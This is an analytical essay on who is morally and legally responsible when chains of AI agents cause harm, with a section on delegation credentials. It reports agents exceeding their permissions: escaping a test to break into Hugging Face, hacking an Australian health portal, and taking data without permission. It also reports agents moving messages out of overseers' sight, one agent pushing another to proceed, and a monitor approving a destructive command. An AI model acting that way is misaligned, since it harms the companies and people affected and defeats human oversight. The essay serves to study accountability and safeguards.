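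By this standard, the user must answer to the colleagues despite never having seen the subagent, because the request helped to cause the deletion and anyone who works on a shared server should protect other people's work on it. The employer and the developer must answer too. Kiener excuses the designer of a backup system that never comes into operation, but that excuse doesn't cover the developer of the supervising model, which reviewed the command and let it through.

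Most philosophers don't recognise answerability without fault as a form of moral responsibility. Kiener argues that it best explains cases like the lorry driver's, but this isn't a proof. Answerability without fault may also give the colleagues less than they want, because someone who was plainly not at fault may need to say little more than that they did their best. The colleagues could receive several sincere explanations and still have nobody to blame.

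### Accepting responsibility in advance

An organisation can assign responsibility before a failure occurs. Thompson proposes that after a failure, investigators should separate individual mistakes from defects in the organisation's structure. The organisation should then appoint specific people to monitor that structure and correct it. If they neglect the job and another failure follows, it will be clear whom to blame, however many others contributed. Investigators therefore need to name who did what, even if nobody wants to punish them. Thompson criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for refusing to do this, which left readers of its report unsure which roles to redesign.

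The user's employer could appoint an engineer to decide which logins agents receive. Because their job would be to control access, that engineer would be answerable for a login that could delete any branch, even if neither they nor the user had ever seen the subagent.

An appointment like this is unfair if the person lacks the means to do the job. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, even when software does most of the flying. According to Elish, regulators let control spread across the system without spreading responsibility in the same way. A developer would repeat this mistake if its terms of service made users responsible for supervising subagents whose tool calls they don't see. Thompson requires that overseers have the information and independence they need, which would rule out such terms.

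List wants regulators to allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system itself is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives accept full responsibility for it. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring AI to be designed to be moral is too demanding. It also argues that transferring responsibility to a group can plausibly fill a gap only if there are independent grounds for holding that group responsible. A contract that settles who will pay for the lost branches doesn't make anyone deserve blame for them.

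### Gaps that may do no harm

Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a gap. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the reasoning. If investigators can trace a harm to a human, that human is responsible and there is no gap. If they can't, and the machine isn't a fitting target for blame, it is a mistake to demand a culprit.

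This is persuasive if someone has investigated properly. But a developer that keeps poor records, or withholds good ones, could make a harm untraceable and then claim that nobody is to blame. The user can't do much about this, because the harness controls what the user sees of the subagent's work.

Danaher accepts that gaps exist and argues that some are welcome. A doctor with two dying patients and one ventilator must fail one of them, and may carry the guilt for years. Letting a machine choose may spare people some of that burden, but only if they accept that nobody is fully responsible for the result. Danaher doesn't claim this is always a good trade, and it would be a poor one in the branch example. Nobody had to sacrifice the colleagues' work to meet another obligation, since asking the user one question could have prevented the loss.

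Having nobody to blame is also easier to accept if other duties are met. Danaher cites a European Commission report that distinguishes having nobody to blame for a harm from having nobody to explain it or pay for it. The colleagues might not mind having nobody to blame if the developer explained the failure and somebody restored their work.

### Could the agent or the whole system be responsible?

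List thinks an AI system could in principle be responsible for its actions. It would have to make moral judgements and act on them, have reasonable access to the information required for those judgements, and control its own choices. The subagent had some control, since it could have declined to delete anything. But it had poor access to information, because it never received the user's conversation and couldn't ask the user questions.

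The system as a whole had more information than either agent. The orchestrator had the user's words, the subagent had the list of branches, and either could have checked who had recently changed the branches. Christian List and Philip Pettit have argued that an organised group can be an agent in its own right. Economists, for example, explain a firm's behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals to the firm itself. List suggests that such groups are AI systems that run on people instead of electronics.

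Pettit illustrates why this matters with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the law held no individual responsible to a degree that matched the harm. Treating the company itself as responsible would have closed the gap.

In a team of agents, the supervising model works a little like a company's compliance department, which List cites as a sign that a company can make moral judgements and act on them. But List also expects a responsible agent to be "conversable", Pettit's term for something that people can challenge with reasons and that can justify its conduct. If the colleagues complained to the agent, it would produce an apology and a justification, but that text might not reflect why the command ran. Unless the harness saved the complaint, the agent would also start its next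 session with no record of it.

Even if the system were responsible, the colleagues would gain little. List would require it to have assets, guarantees or insurance to pay for the harm it does, and someone else would have to provide them. The developer already has assets, and as a company it is a much clearer example of a group agent than its product is. List also holds that making the system responsible wouldn't excuse the people who designed it or authorised its use.

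### Consequences that never reach the agent

DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that organisations can trust human delegates partly because people know before they act that they may lose their job or professional standing over a bad decision. An AI agent has no career at stake when it selects an action. If it does harm, engineers may retrain the model or restrict its tools, but the consequences fall on the people and organisations around it. DeBardeleben calls this difference accountability asymmetry.

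The asymmetry is greater in a delegation chain. If the user had run the delete command personally, they might have checked the list first to avoid angering colleagues. The orchestrator and the subagent had no such reason to check, and the user never saw the command.

One objection is that making the company liable is enough, as it is with autopilots and medical devices. DeBardeleben partly agrees, since liability gives companies a reason to be careful. But liability affects an agent's actions only if it leads the company to add controls that operate before the agent acts, such as independent approval of risky commands. Without such controls, liability only determines who pays for the damage afterwards.

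Developers might also build agents that care about their own future, so that penalties could deter them. DeBardeleben warns that an agent with a strong interest in its own survival might hide its mistakes or resist shutdown.

The asymmetry means that agents lack one of the safeguards organisations rely on when they delegate to people, so something else has to take its place. The argument doesn't show that agents are less reliable than people. Many people take care even when nobody would catch them, and training can make a model careful too. DeBardeleben accepts that AI systems will outperform many humans at many tasks.

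It also shows a limit of List's account. An AI system could meet all of List's conditions for responsibility and still be indifferent to punishment. People could justly blame such a system, but that wouldn't protect anyone's branches.

### A developer that blames its agent

Suppose the developer tells the colleagues that the company is not responsible because its agent is autonomous. In the usual commercial sense, "autonomous" means that the user wasn't involved. The developer was still involved, because it chose what the subagent was told and supplied the model that approved the deletion. *Behind the Paper*, an essay on a relational theory of AI agency, warns that talk of autonomy can hide such arrangements, and that accountability weakens when people's roles become unclear.

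Each position has a different implication for the developer's claim:

| Position | Implication for the developer |
|---|---|
| Matthias | It may escape blame for a deletion it couldn't have predicted, but may still be responsible for selling the agent without proper warnings |
| Thompson | It should identify who made the relevant design decisions and appoint someone to correct them |
| Elish | It should not shift the blame to a user who had little control |
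| Kiener | It owes the colleagues an answer even if it did nothing wrong |
| Tigard | It is in the clear only if the harm really can't be traced to its people |
| Danaher | It could defend a gap for some tragic choices, but not for a careless deletion |
| List | In a high-stakes setting, it must show that the agent is fit to be held responsible or ensure that legal representatives accept full responsibility |
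| DeBardeleben | The more an agent can change without review, the more controls the deployment needs |

Matthias's and Tigard's arguments are the most helpful to the developer, but both depend on facts the developer would have to establish. If it had logged similar deletions, it would struggle to show that this one was unforeseeable.

DeBardeleben applies the argument to an incident in July 2026, when an agent running on OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It took roughly 17,600 actions over several days without a human directing each one. The agent was still pursuing the task it had received, although some accounts described the models as having gone "rogue". OpenAI had told it to attempt advanced hacking, made it less likely to refuse, and relied on containment that failed.

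## Who is liable in law when a chain of agents does harm?

Nobody can sue the subagent that deleted the branches, because it isn't a legal person. It can't own property, sign a contract or appear in court. Anyone who wants compensation has to claim against the people or companies involved, and needs a legal ground for doing so.

The colleagues may have no claim, since code that employees write at work normally belongs to their employer. Suppose one of the branches held two weeks of work by a freelancer who shares the team's server. The freelancer could try to claim under negligence, contract, product liability or agency law. The details differ between countries, and the rules below come mostly from common-law systems and the European Union.

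### Negligence

To win a negligence case, a claimant must usually show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) summarises California's version, under which people are liable for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care, except to the extent that the injured person brought the injury on themselves.

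The freelancer could accuse almost everyone in the chain of carelessness:

| Possible defendant | The freelancer's argument | The likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Gave a vague request to an agent that could reach a shared server | Never saw the command and had no reason to expect it |
| The employer | Gave the agent a login that could delete any branch | Relied on the supplier's automatic review |
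| The maker of the harness | Knew that its supervising model misses some dangerous commands | Advised customers to review high-stakes changes themselves |
| The model developer | Trained a model that turns "clean up" into "delete" | Didn't choose the instructions, tools or permissions |
| The tool provider | Let one command delete dozens of branches | Carried out a valid command from a valid login |
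| The operator of an outside subagent, if there was one | Deleted the branches without asking whose they were | Did what the assignment asked |

In Claude Code, Anthropic supplies both the harness and the model, so it couldn't use the model developer's reply.

The employer is the easiest party to sue, because employers generally answer for their employees' carelessness at work. The freelancer wouldn't need to sue the user personally. The employer also made its own decision about the login, and its reliance on automatic review would be harder to defend if the supplier had warned against it. OpenAI, for example, tells companies in *Misalignment monitoring* that its monitoring can miss problems and that they should keep human approval for consequential actions. But a court might give such a warning less weight if the supplier's own research showed that people approve most of the dangerous commands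 they see.

A negligence claim might fail because of the kind of loss, even when the carelessness is clear. Courts in many countries are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses unless the parties had some special relationship, and it is debatable whether deleted data counts as damaged property. A claim against the harness maker is especially vulnerable, because the maker has probably never dealt with the freelancer.

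### Blaming the AI

The table omits one excuse, which is that the agent acted by itself. Air Canada made a similar argument in a dispute over a chatbot on its website. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. It replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid CA$1,630.36 for two flights, and the airline refused a partial refund.

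In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation. It found that Air Canada owed its customer, Moffatt, a duty of care, that the airline failed to take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another.

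Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that this in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it a remarkable submission. News reports later attributed the words "separate legal entity" to the airline, but they were Rivers's paraphrase of its argument.

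The decision is famous but carries little legal weight. Business Law Today notes that it didn't come from a court, and Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The airline never explained its argument and relied on contract terms without producing them, so a better-prepared company might do better. The case also involved only one company and one chatbot on its own website, so there was no chain of agents to divide responsibility among.

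The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system autonomously caused the harm. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC, an American privacy organisation. A state Senate committee knew of no defendant who had won with this argument, so the law is mainly preventive.

The statute doesn't make anyone liable by itself, because claimants still have to prove every part of their case. Two business groups had feared that the bill would exclude evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, but the enacted text expressly allows all three. Under the statute, the harness maker couldn't defend itself by saying that the subagent acted alone, but it could still argue that the employer should have protected the branches.

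### Contract

A contract claim may require only a broken promise, not carelessness, but contracts mostly bind and benefit the parties who made them. The freelancer may have a contract with the employer, and the employer has one with the agent's supplier, but the freelancer and the supplier probably have no contract with each other.

The employer might compensate the freelancer and then try to recover the money from the supplier, but suppliers usually write the contract terms and often cap what they owe. JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* advises companies that deploy AI to vet their suppliers, document how they use it and allocate responsibility clearly in contracts. A large customer can negotiate how responsibility is allocated, but a programmer who subscribes online generally has to accept the supplier's terms.

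### Defective products

Product liability lets an injured person claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the revised Product Liability Directive, extends this to software. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still covers older ones. It may be hard to decide which directive applies to an agent that was on sale before that date and has been updated many times since.

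A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the product may change as it learns and how it may interact with other products. They must also consider any failure of a product whose purpose is to prevent damage, which fairly describes a supervising model.

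Several of the Directive's rules suit a chain of components well:

- The manufacturer answers for defective components that it integrated or allowed others to connect, and the component's maker can be liable too.
- A digital service counts as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. A model that runs on its developer's servers would probably qualify.
- When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the whole amount from any of them. The companies can then sort out the shares among themselves.
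- A third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce what a liable company owes the injured person, and neither does a contract.

The claimant also gets help with evidence. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose the evidence it has, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must also presume a defect or causal link that seems likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption. These rules matter because even good methods for tracing a failed run often identify the wrong step. If one manufacturer is liable for the orchestrator, the subagent and the supervising model, the claimant doesn't have to show which of them went wrong.

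The unpredictability of AI is only a narrow defence. A manufacturer is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, but member states may remove this defence. Anthropic would struggle to use it for the branch deletion because it had already logged a similar incident.

None of this helps the freelancer, whose branch was professional data. The Directive covers death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data "not used for professional purposes". A colleague with a hobby project on the server could have claimed for the loss of that branch, but those whose livelihoods depended on their branches would have to rely on national law.

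The tool provider may also fall outside the Directive. Git is free and open-source, and the Directive exempts such software when its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. A company that sells hosting for Git projects couldn't rely on this exemption for its own service.

### The old rule on subagents

Agency law covers people who act on behalf of others, such as an estate agent who sells a client's house. Under a long-standing rule, an agent who appoints a subagent to do part of the job is responsible to the principal (the person the agent acts for) for what the subagent does. If a landlord hires a letting agent, and the letting agent hires a second firm that loses the rent, the landlord can claim against the letting agent, who can then claim against the second firm.

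In the branch deletion case, the rule would make the orchestrator liable to the user for what the subagent did. But the orchestrator has no money to pay damages and can't owe anyone a duty. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, notes that the law currently treats AI as software or property. The rule assumes a chain of persons, each of whom can sue the one below. When the orchestrator and subagent are both programs, the user can't sue the orchestrator and the orchestrator can't sue the subagent, although work can still be assigned down the chain.

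The company that supplied the orchestrator could take the orchestrator's place in the chain. This would work best if the company had promised to carry out the cleanup as a service. But most software suppliers don't agree to act as their customers' agents, a role that would bring duties of loyalty as well as care. Krook also points out that an AI agent's developer sets limits that the user can't change. This differs from the position of a letting agent, who doesn't normally have standing instructions from a third party.

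The rule has limits even among people. A manager who passes a job to a colleague usually isn't responsible for that colleague's conduct in the way an appointing agent would be, because both work for the same employer. An orchestrator and a subagent in one product are arguably more like those two employees than two independent firms.

The simplest alternative is to treat the whole system as its user's equipment. The freelancer could then argue that the employer deleted the branch with its own software, much as Air Canada misinformed a passenger through its own website. Outsiders would know whom to sue, but this approach can be hard on a user who had no way to inspect the system.

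### Duties that regulators enforce

The EU's AI Act sets rules of conduct mainly for providers, who develop an AI system or put it on the market under their own name, and deployers, who use it in their work. Its stricter duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider of such a system must manage risks and design the system so that people can oversee it, while the deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee it. A coding agent that tidies a repository would probably not count as high-risk.

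The Act gives the freelancer no right to compensation, but a breach of it can support a claim by someone whom the Product Liability Directive does protect, because courts must presume a product is defective when it violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered.

In January 2026, Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. Srinivasan, a lawyer writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, calls it the first government framework aimed specifically at agentic systems. The framework is guidance, so ignoring it doesn't by itself make a company liable, but a judge might consult such guidance when deciding what a careful company would have done.

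### When several companies' agents interact

Srinivasan mainly argues that these laws assume one AI system with an identifiable developer and a person who authorised its use. That assumption fails when an agent chooses other companies' agents while it works.

Suppose the user's agent passes the cleanup to the hosting company's agent, which asks a third company's agent to rank the branches by age. The host's agent writes 5 December as 05/12, and the ranking agent reads it as 12 May. A branch from this week therefore appears seven months old, and the host's agent deletes it. Each agent follows its own company's date format, and no person chose this combination of agents.

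Srinivasan identifies a problem with each of three legal doctrines. American product liability has special rules for the makers of component parts, but these assume that somebody selected the parts in advance. In a chain of agents, a court would have to decide whether the user's agent "assembled" a product out of the other two agents, and whether its developer is liable for the result. Similarly, the EU Directive makes a manufacturer liable for outside components only if it authorised or consented to the connection. A company that publishes a list of approved agents has plainly consented to those, but it is much less clear that a company consents to whatever its agent finds on the internet.

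The second doctrine, *respondeat superior*, makes employers liable for harm their employees do in the course of the job. Srinivasan argues that it needs a principal who authorised the specific action, and that nobody did so here. This overstates the requirement, since employers are often liable for acts they never authorised, and even for acts they forbade. The greater obstacle is that the ranking agent is neither an employee nor a person, and the company behind it is an independent business.

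Finally, the freelancer could sue all three companies together as joint wrongdoers. They would have to show what each company contributed, but Srinivasan reports that most systems don't record what passes between agents. This is the most serious of the three problems, and better records would only partly solve it. A log would show the confusion over the date, but a court would still have to decide whether the host should have written the month in words or the ranking company should have checked.

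On its wording, California's law denies the autonomy defence to every company that developed or used an AI system alleged to have caused the harm, although Srinivasan also criticises it for failing to specify which of several companies loses the defence. The law leaves open how far each company can blame the others, because it expressly permits evidence of their fault. A claimant could face three defendants who accept that software can't be to blame but each blame a different company.

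The criticism applies more to the near future than to the present, because companies still rarely connect their agents to other companies' agents deliberately. Srinivasan expects that courts will have to improvise when such cases reach them, and proposes rules on logging, identity and shared liability so that they don't have to.

### When an agent hires a person

A chain of agents can also end with a human. Krook describes RentAHuman, a platform where AI agents post paid jobs for people. One listing from February 2026 asked for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to the agent's user at the door of a club in Barcelona.

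Suppose a user tells an agent to recover a missing parcel, and the agent pays a courier to collect one that belongs to a neighbour. Theft requires a guilty state of mind, but the courier thought the job was legitimate, the user asked for something lawful, and the agent can't have a guilty mind in law.

Under the innocent agent principle, long established in criminal law, someone who unknowingly carries out a crime isn't guilty, and the person who set them to it is treated as having committed it. The principle applies if the user planned the theft, even if several AI agents stood between the user and the courier, but not if the plan began with the AI agent. Krook also considers an anonymous user, whose intentions nobody can establish.

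An English criminal case shows the same difficulty. In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot about his plan to kill the queen, and its replies encouraged him. Police arrested him in the grounds of a royal residence, where he was carrying a crossbow. The judge found that the chatbot's words were part of the reason for the crime but did not decide whether the chatbot was culpable. Krook thinks a person who had written the same words would probably have been guilty as an accessory.

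The neighbour has a better chance in civil law, which often protects owners even against honest mistakes. The courier, who knew least about the plan, may have to return the parcel or pay for it. Krook's proposals for criminal law would make both users and the people whom agents hire, such as the courier, strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. Strict liability requires no guilty mind. Developers would be liable for public harm and systemic risks.

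### Who answered for the Hugging Face intrusion

The many agents in the largest incident of 2026 all came from one company. OpenAI built the models that broke into Hugging Face in July. It also ran the tests and controlled the environment the agents escaped from. Because OpenAI was the developer, harness maker, deployer and user, it could not shift blame to anyone else in the chain.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were meant to work separately found a way to leave each other messages. They shared discoveries and adopted one another's goals. One agent recognised that it shouldn't damage a real company's systems and paused, but another set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. No person had authorised either agent to issue or obey such an order.

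OpenAI described these as "dangerous actions that no human directed". The lack of human direction would not be a defence in a California court, but Hugging Face would still have to show that OpenAI had failed to take reasonable care. OpenAI's own account contains evidence for both sides. In late May, a team inside the company had noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. A claimant would argue that the company had enough warning, even if the people who had noticed the activity were not the ones who decided to resume the tests.

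Identifying the responsible company took longer than it should have. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July, the day after a security alert. OpenAI notified Hugging Face and announced its involvement on 21 July. It later published a technical report, isolated the model mainly responsible and delayed some training. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an independent investigation of the models' behaviour. OpenAI's explanation was fairly full, but OpenAI also held most of the evidence.

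### The Medicare breach and the delay

An earlier intrusion went unreported for almost three months. In June, OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test, and the agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health insurance programme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described the intrusion as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

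Documents later tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) set out in order, show where the time went:

| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after reviewing billions of runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox for security tips |
| 11 September | Services Australia notices the email, almost 36 hours later |
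| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability |

OpenAI therefore waited at least 29 days after recording the breach. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company told the government it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts". The government was also slow, as the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email arrived.

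TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reports that Australia already requires companies to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours and may extend a similar duty to companies whose AI causes one. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told the outlet, "We would prosecute humans who did such hacking."

No prosecution followed. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the federal police had not received a formal report of a crime or opened an investigation. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it hadn't technically broken the law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law, but no court has considered the question.

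In November, the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One is to consider a new offence, which a company would commit if a model it developed did harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors wouldn't have to find an employee who intended the break-in, because the crime would be the company's failure to prevent it. The government also plans a regulator that can penalise AI companies for failing to report incidents quickly. It intends to introduce the legislation in 2027.

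### Disclosure at the company's discretion

People can't claim for a harm they never hear about, or against a company they can't identify. In September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six incidents. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had promised the framework after outsiders revealed that its agents had been using a German wiki as a message board. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI still decides which incidents to publish.

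The total had reached 19 incidents by mid-October. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them only months later, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one case, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission, and the model that graded its work didn't consistently flag this as a problem. A company that relies on such a grader may fail to disclose what its agents did because it doesn't know about it.

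US law does little to fill the gap. California requires the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office. But Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover events like these. The EU's AI Act may require providers to report some of these events.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents. According to the Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, both acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to report. Australia's planned law will probably give companies that report in time some protection from penalties, but the government has not yet set the deadline.

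## Can permissions and identity records keep authority traceable?

The Git server's log would probably list the user as the person who deleted the branches, because the subagent used the user's login. The freelancer who lost two weeks of work could learn from the log whose login was used, but not that an agent had issued the command, that another agent had assigned it the job, or what the user had asked for. Security researchers want every action an agent takes to be traceable, so that anyone entitled to ask can find out who authorised it, through whom, and within what limits.

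### How a chain of credentials works

Each agent needs an identity separate from its user's. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, describe access tokens that name the user and the agent in separate fields, so a service can tell who is acting and for whom. A product name isn't specific enough, because thousands of copies of an agent may be running at once. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, therefore propose an identifier for each instance, which is roughly one chat session. They compare it to the tail number of an individual aircraft.

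The agent also needs a credential that states what it may do. *SentinelAgent* (2026) defines a delegation credential that names the party granting the authority and the agent receiving it, lists the permitted actions, describes their purpose and sets an expiry time. The credential also carries a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can check. It includes a hash of the previous credential in the chain, a short fingerprint that changes if that credential is altered. The chain must start with a human user, and the agent that receives one credential must be the one that grants the next.

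Under attenuation, an agent can't pass on permissions it doesn't hold. *AgentCap* (2026) rejects any request to do so as malformed. It also limits which types of agent may delegate to which, and how long a delegation chain may grow.

Some credentials let an agent narrow its own permissions without contacting whoever issued them. *CAPMAS* (2026) does this with macaroons, tokens whose holder can add a restriction and compute a new signature from the old one:

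new signature = HMAC(old signature, "domain = Projects")

An agent can add a restriction to a token before passing it on. It computes a new signature from the old one and the restriction using HMAC, a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and passes on only the new signature. The next agent can add further restrictions but can't remove this one, because that would require the old signature. In the example from *CAPMAS*, an orchestrator limits the token to one domain, and a manager agent then limits it to reading before passing it to a database agent. Many web services use signed tokens that nobody can edit, so an agent that delegates with one has to hand over all of its access.

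A user must also be able to withdraw authority. *AgentCap* rechecks every credential in the chain, from last to first, each time an agent acts, so revoking the orchestrator's credential also disables the subagent's. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) calls setting up a chain "the easy half of the problem", because news of a revocation has to reach every service that accepts the credentials. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a scheme where a subagent's credential lapses unless its parent regularly proves that it is still active. If the proofs are due every 30 seconds, a subagent might keep deleting branches for about that long after its parent has stopped.

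Revocation is harder when a subagent works for two orchestrators and only one withdraws the authority it delegated. *VERA* (2026) aims to remove only the permissions that depended on that delegation. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) considers a case where an agent higher up the chain shows signs of compromise but nobody has revoked anything. The subagent's credential is still valid, so someone has to decide in advance whether to restrict it anyway.

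The last part is a log that nobody can secretly change. Each entry contains a hash of the one before, so an altered entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next. A company that controls the whole log could still recompute every later hash, so someone outside the company should keep a copy of a recent hash. Even an unaltered log may be incomplete, especially if it relies on agents to report what their subagents did.

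### The branch deletion with narrower permissions

Suppose the harness gives each party in the branch example its own set of permissions:

| Party | Read | Write | Delete | Publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Orchestrator | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Subagent | yes | yes | no | no |

Each set is contained in the one above it:

{read, write} ⊆ {read, write, delete} ⊆ {read, write, delete, publish}

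The subagent lists the branches, guesses which are old, and sends the delete command. The server checks the subagent's credential, finds no permission to delete, and refuses. The refusal doesn't depend on how the orchestrator worded the assignment or on whether the supervising model noticed the danger.

If the subagent inherits the orchestrator's credential instead, it can read, write and delete, so the same command succeeds. It still can't publish, because the orchestrator never had that permission.

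Attenuation prevents the accident only if someone decides that the subagent shouldn't be able to delete branches. In the original example, the orchestrator assigned the subagent to delete branches, so an orchestrator that matched permissions to the assignment would have granted permission to delete. The attenuation rule allows this because the orchestrator holds that permission. If the server refused the subagent's request, the orchestrator could also delete the branches itself. The server also has to distinguish deleting from writing, which takes some care with Git because the command that uploads changes can also delete or overwrite a remote branch.

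A credential that covered only branches the user had created would have worked better. The agent could then have misunderstood "clean up" completely without harming the colleagues. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, call this kind of limit resource scoping and distinguish it from task scoping, which limits the kinds of work an agent may do. They recommend resource scoping as the foundation because files and databases are easy to list and ordinary software can enforce the limits.

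*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) compared what an attacker who takes over a subagent can do with an inherited credential and with one narrowed to the subagent's task. In a simulated environment with 8,100 possible actions, the subagent could perform all of them with the inherited credential, but an average of only 1.5 with the narrowed one across 2,000 random scenarios. This difference is mostly a result of the set-up, since the inherited credential covered every action and the tasks were tiny.

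Their attacks on the access-control program itself are more informative. The program withstood 11 kinds of attack and rejected all 200,000 forged or altered tokens, but it accepted a stolen token from an attacker who could also present the victim's identity. The tests did not involve a language model, and both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

### What the main proposals establish

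South and colleagues build on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another, or let a calendar app read their flight bookings. The user logs in with an identity provider, registers the agent there, and signs a delegation token. A service can then check three tokens. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and the delegation token links the other two and sets limits and an expiry time. The paper describes a design and reports no experiments. The design's main strength is that much of the web already runs on these standards.

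When one agent delegates to another, South and colleagues want the second agent to state precisely how it interprets the limits, such as "read-only access" to two columns of a named dataset, and the user or the first agent to approve that interpretation. In the branch example, the subagent might have replied that it would delete any remote branch whose name looked old, and the user could have objected. But if the orchestrator had been the one to approve the reply, it might have confirmed its own misreading.

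An ordinary OAuth token works with one service. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) points out that such a token can't connect an agent's activity across services or link subagents to the agent that created them. The paper's proposed identifiers could record those links. In a hypothetical example, a user's agent creates subagents, some of them on other companies' systems, to make scam phone calls. The telephone company records each subagent's ID, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user.

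Chan and colleagues admit that the police could probably trace such calls through internet addresses, only more slowly. A user could break the link between two sessions by copying text from one into the other by hand. Unless a service can verify that an ID belongs to the agent presenting it, a scammer could use someone else's and get an innocent person accused. Chan and colleagues recommend limited trials, mainly where agents move large sums or contact people, and don't want services to shut out agents without IDs.

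Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, add delegation to the permission systems that organisations already have. Their software keeps an up-to-date map of who has delegated to whom. They proved that, if the existing system meets certain conditions, an agent can get access to a resource only when all of the following hold:

- Some human has permission to use the resource in that way.
- An unbroken chain of valid delegations runs from that human to the agent.
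- The agent has an active session in the part of the organisation that the resource belongs to.

If a delegation expires and no other human meets all three conditions, the agent loses access.

The theorem guarantees that access can be traced to an authorised human, but not that permissions narrow as they are delegated. Ibrahim and Li leave each organisation to define what counts as narrower. The subagent in the branch example could satisfy every condition, since the user was able to delete branches, the chain was unbroken and the session belonged to the right project. To stop it, the organisation would need an extra restriction on the subagent's delegation. The theorem also requires only that an agent's access trace back to *some* authorised human. If the agent serves two people, that human might not be the one whose request it is carrying out.

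Ibrahim and Li also timed the extra checks on synthetic data. In the largest test, with about 786,000 recorded relationships, the median check took just under 7 milliseconds. Some checks were much slower, and the average check took 2.2 times as long as it did without the additions. Even so, a few milliseconds hardly matter to an agent that waits seconds for its model to respond.

These designs usually rely on an organisation or identity provider that everyone involved trusts. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme for settings without one, such as markets where anonymous agents trade with each other. The scheme records identities on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. An agent's identity combines a hash of its model, measurements of its behaviour, a cryptographic key and a delegation from a human owner.

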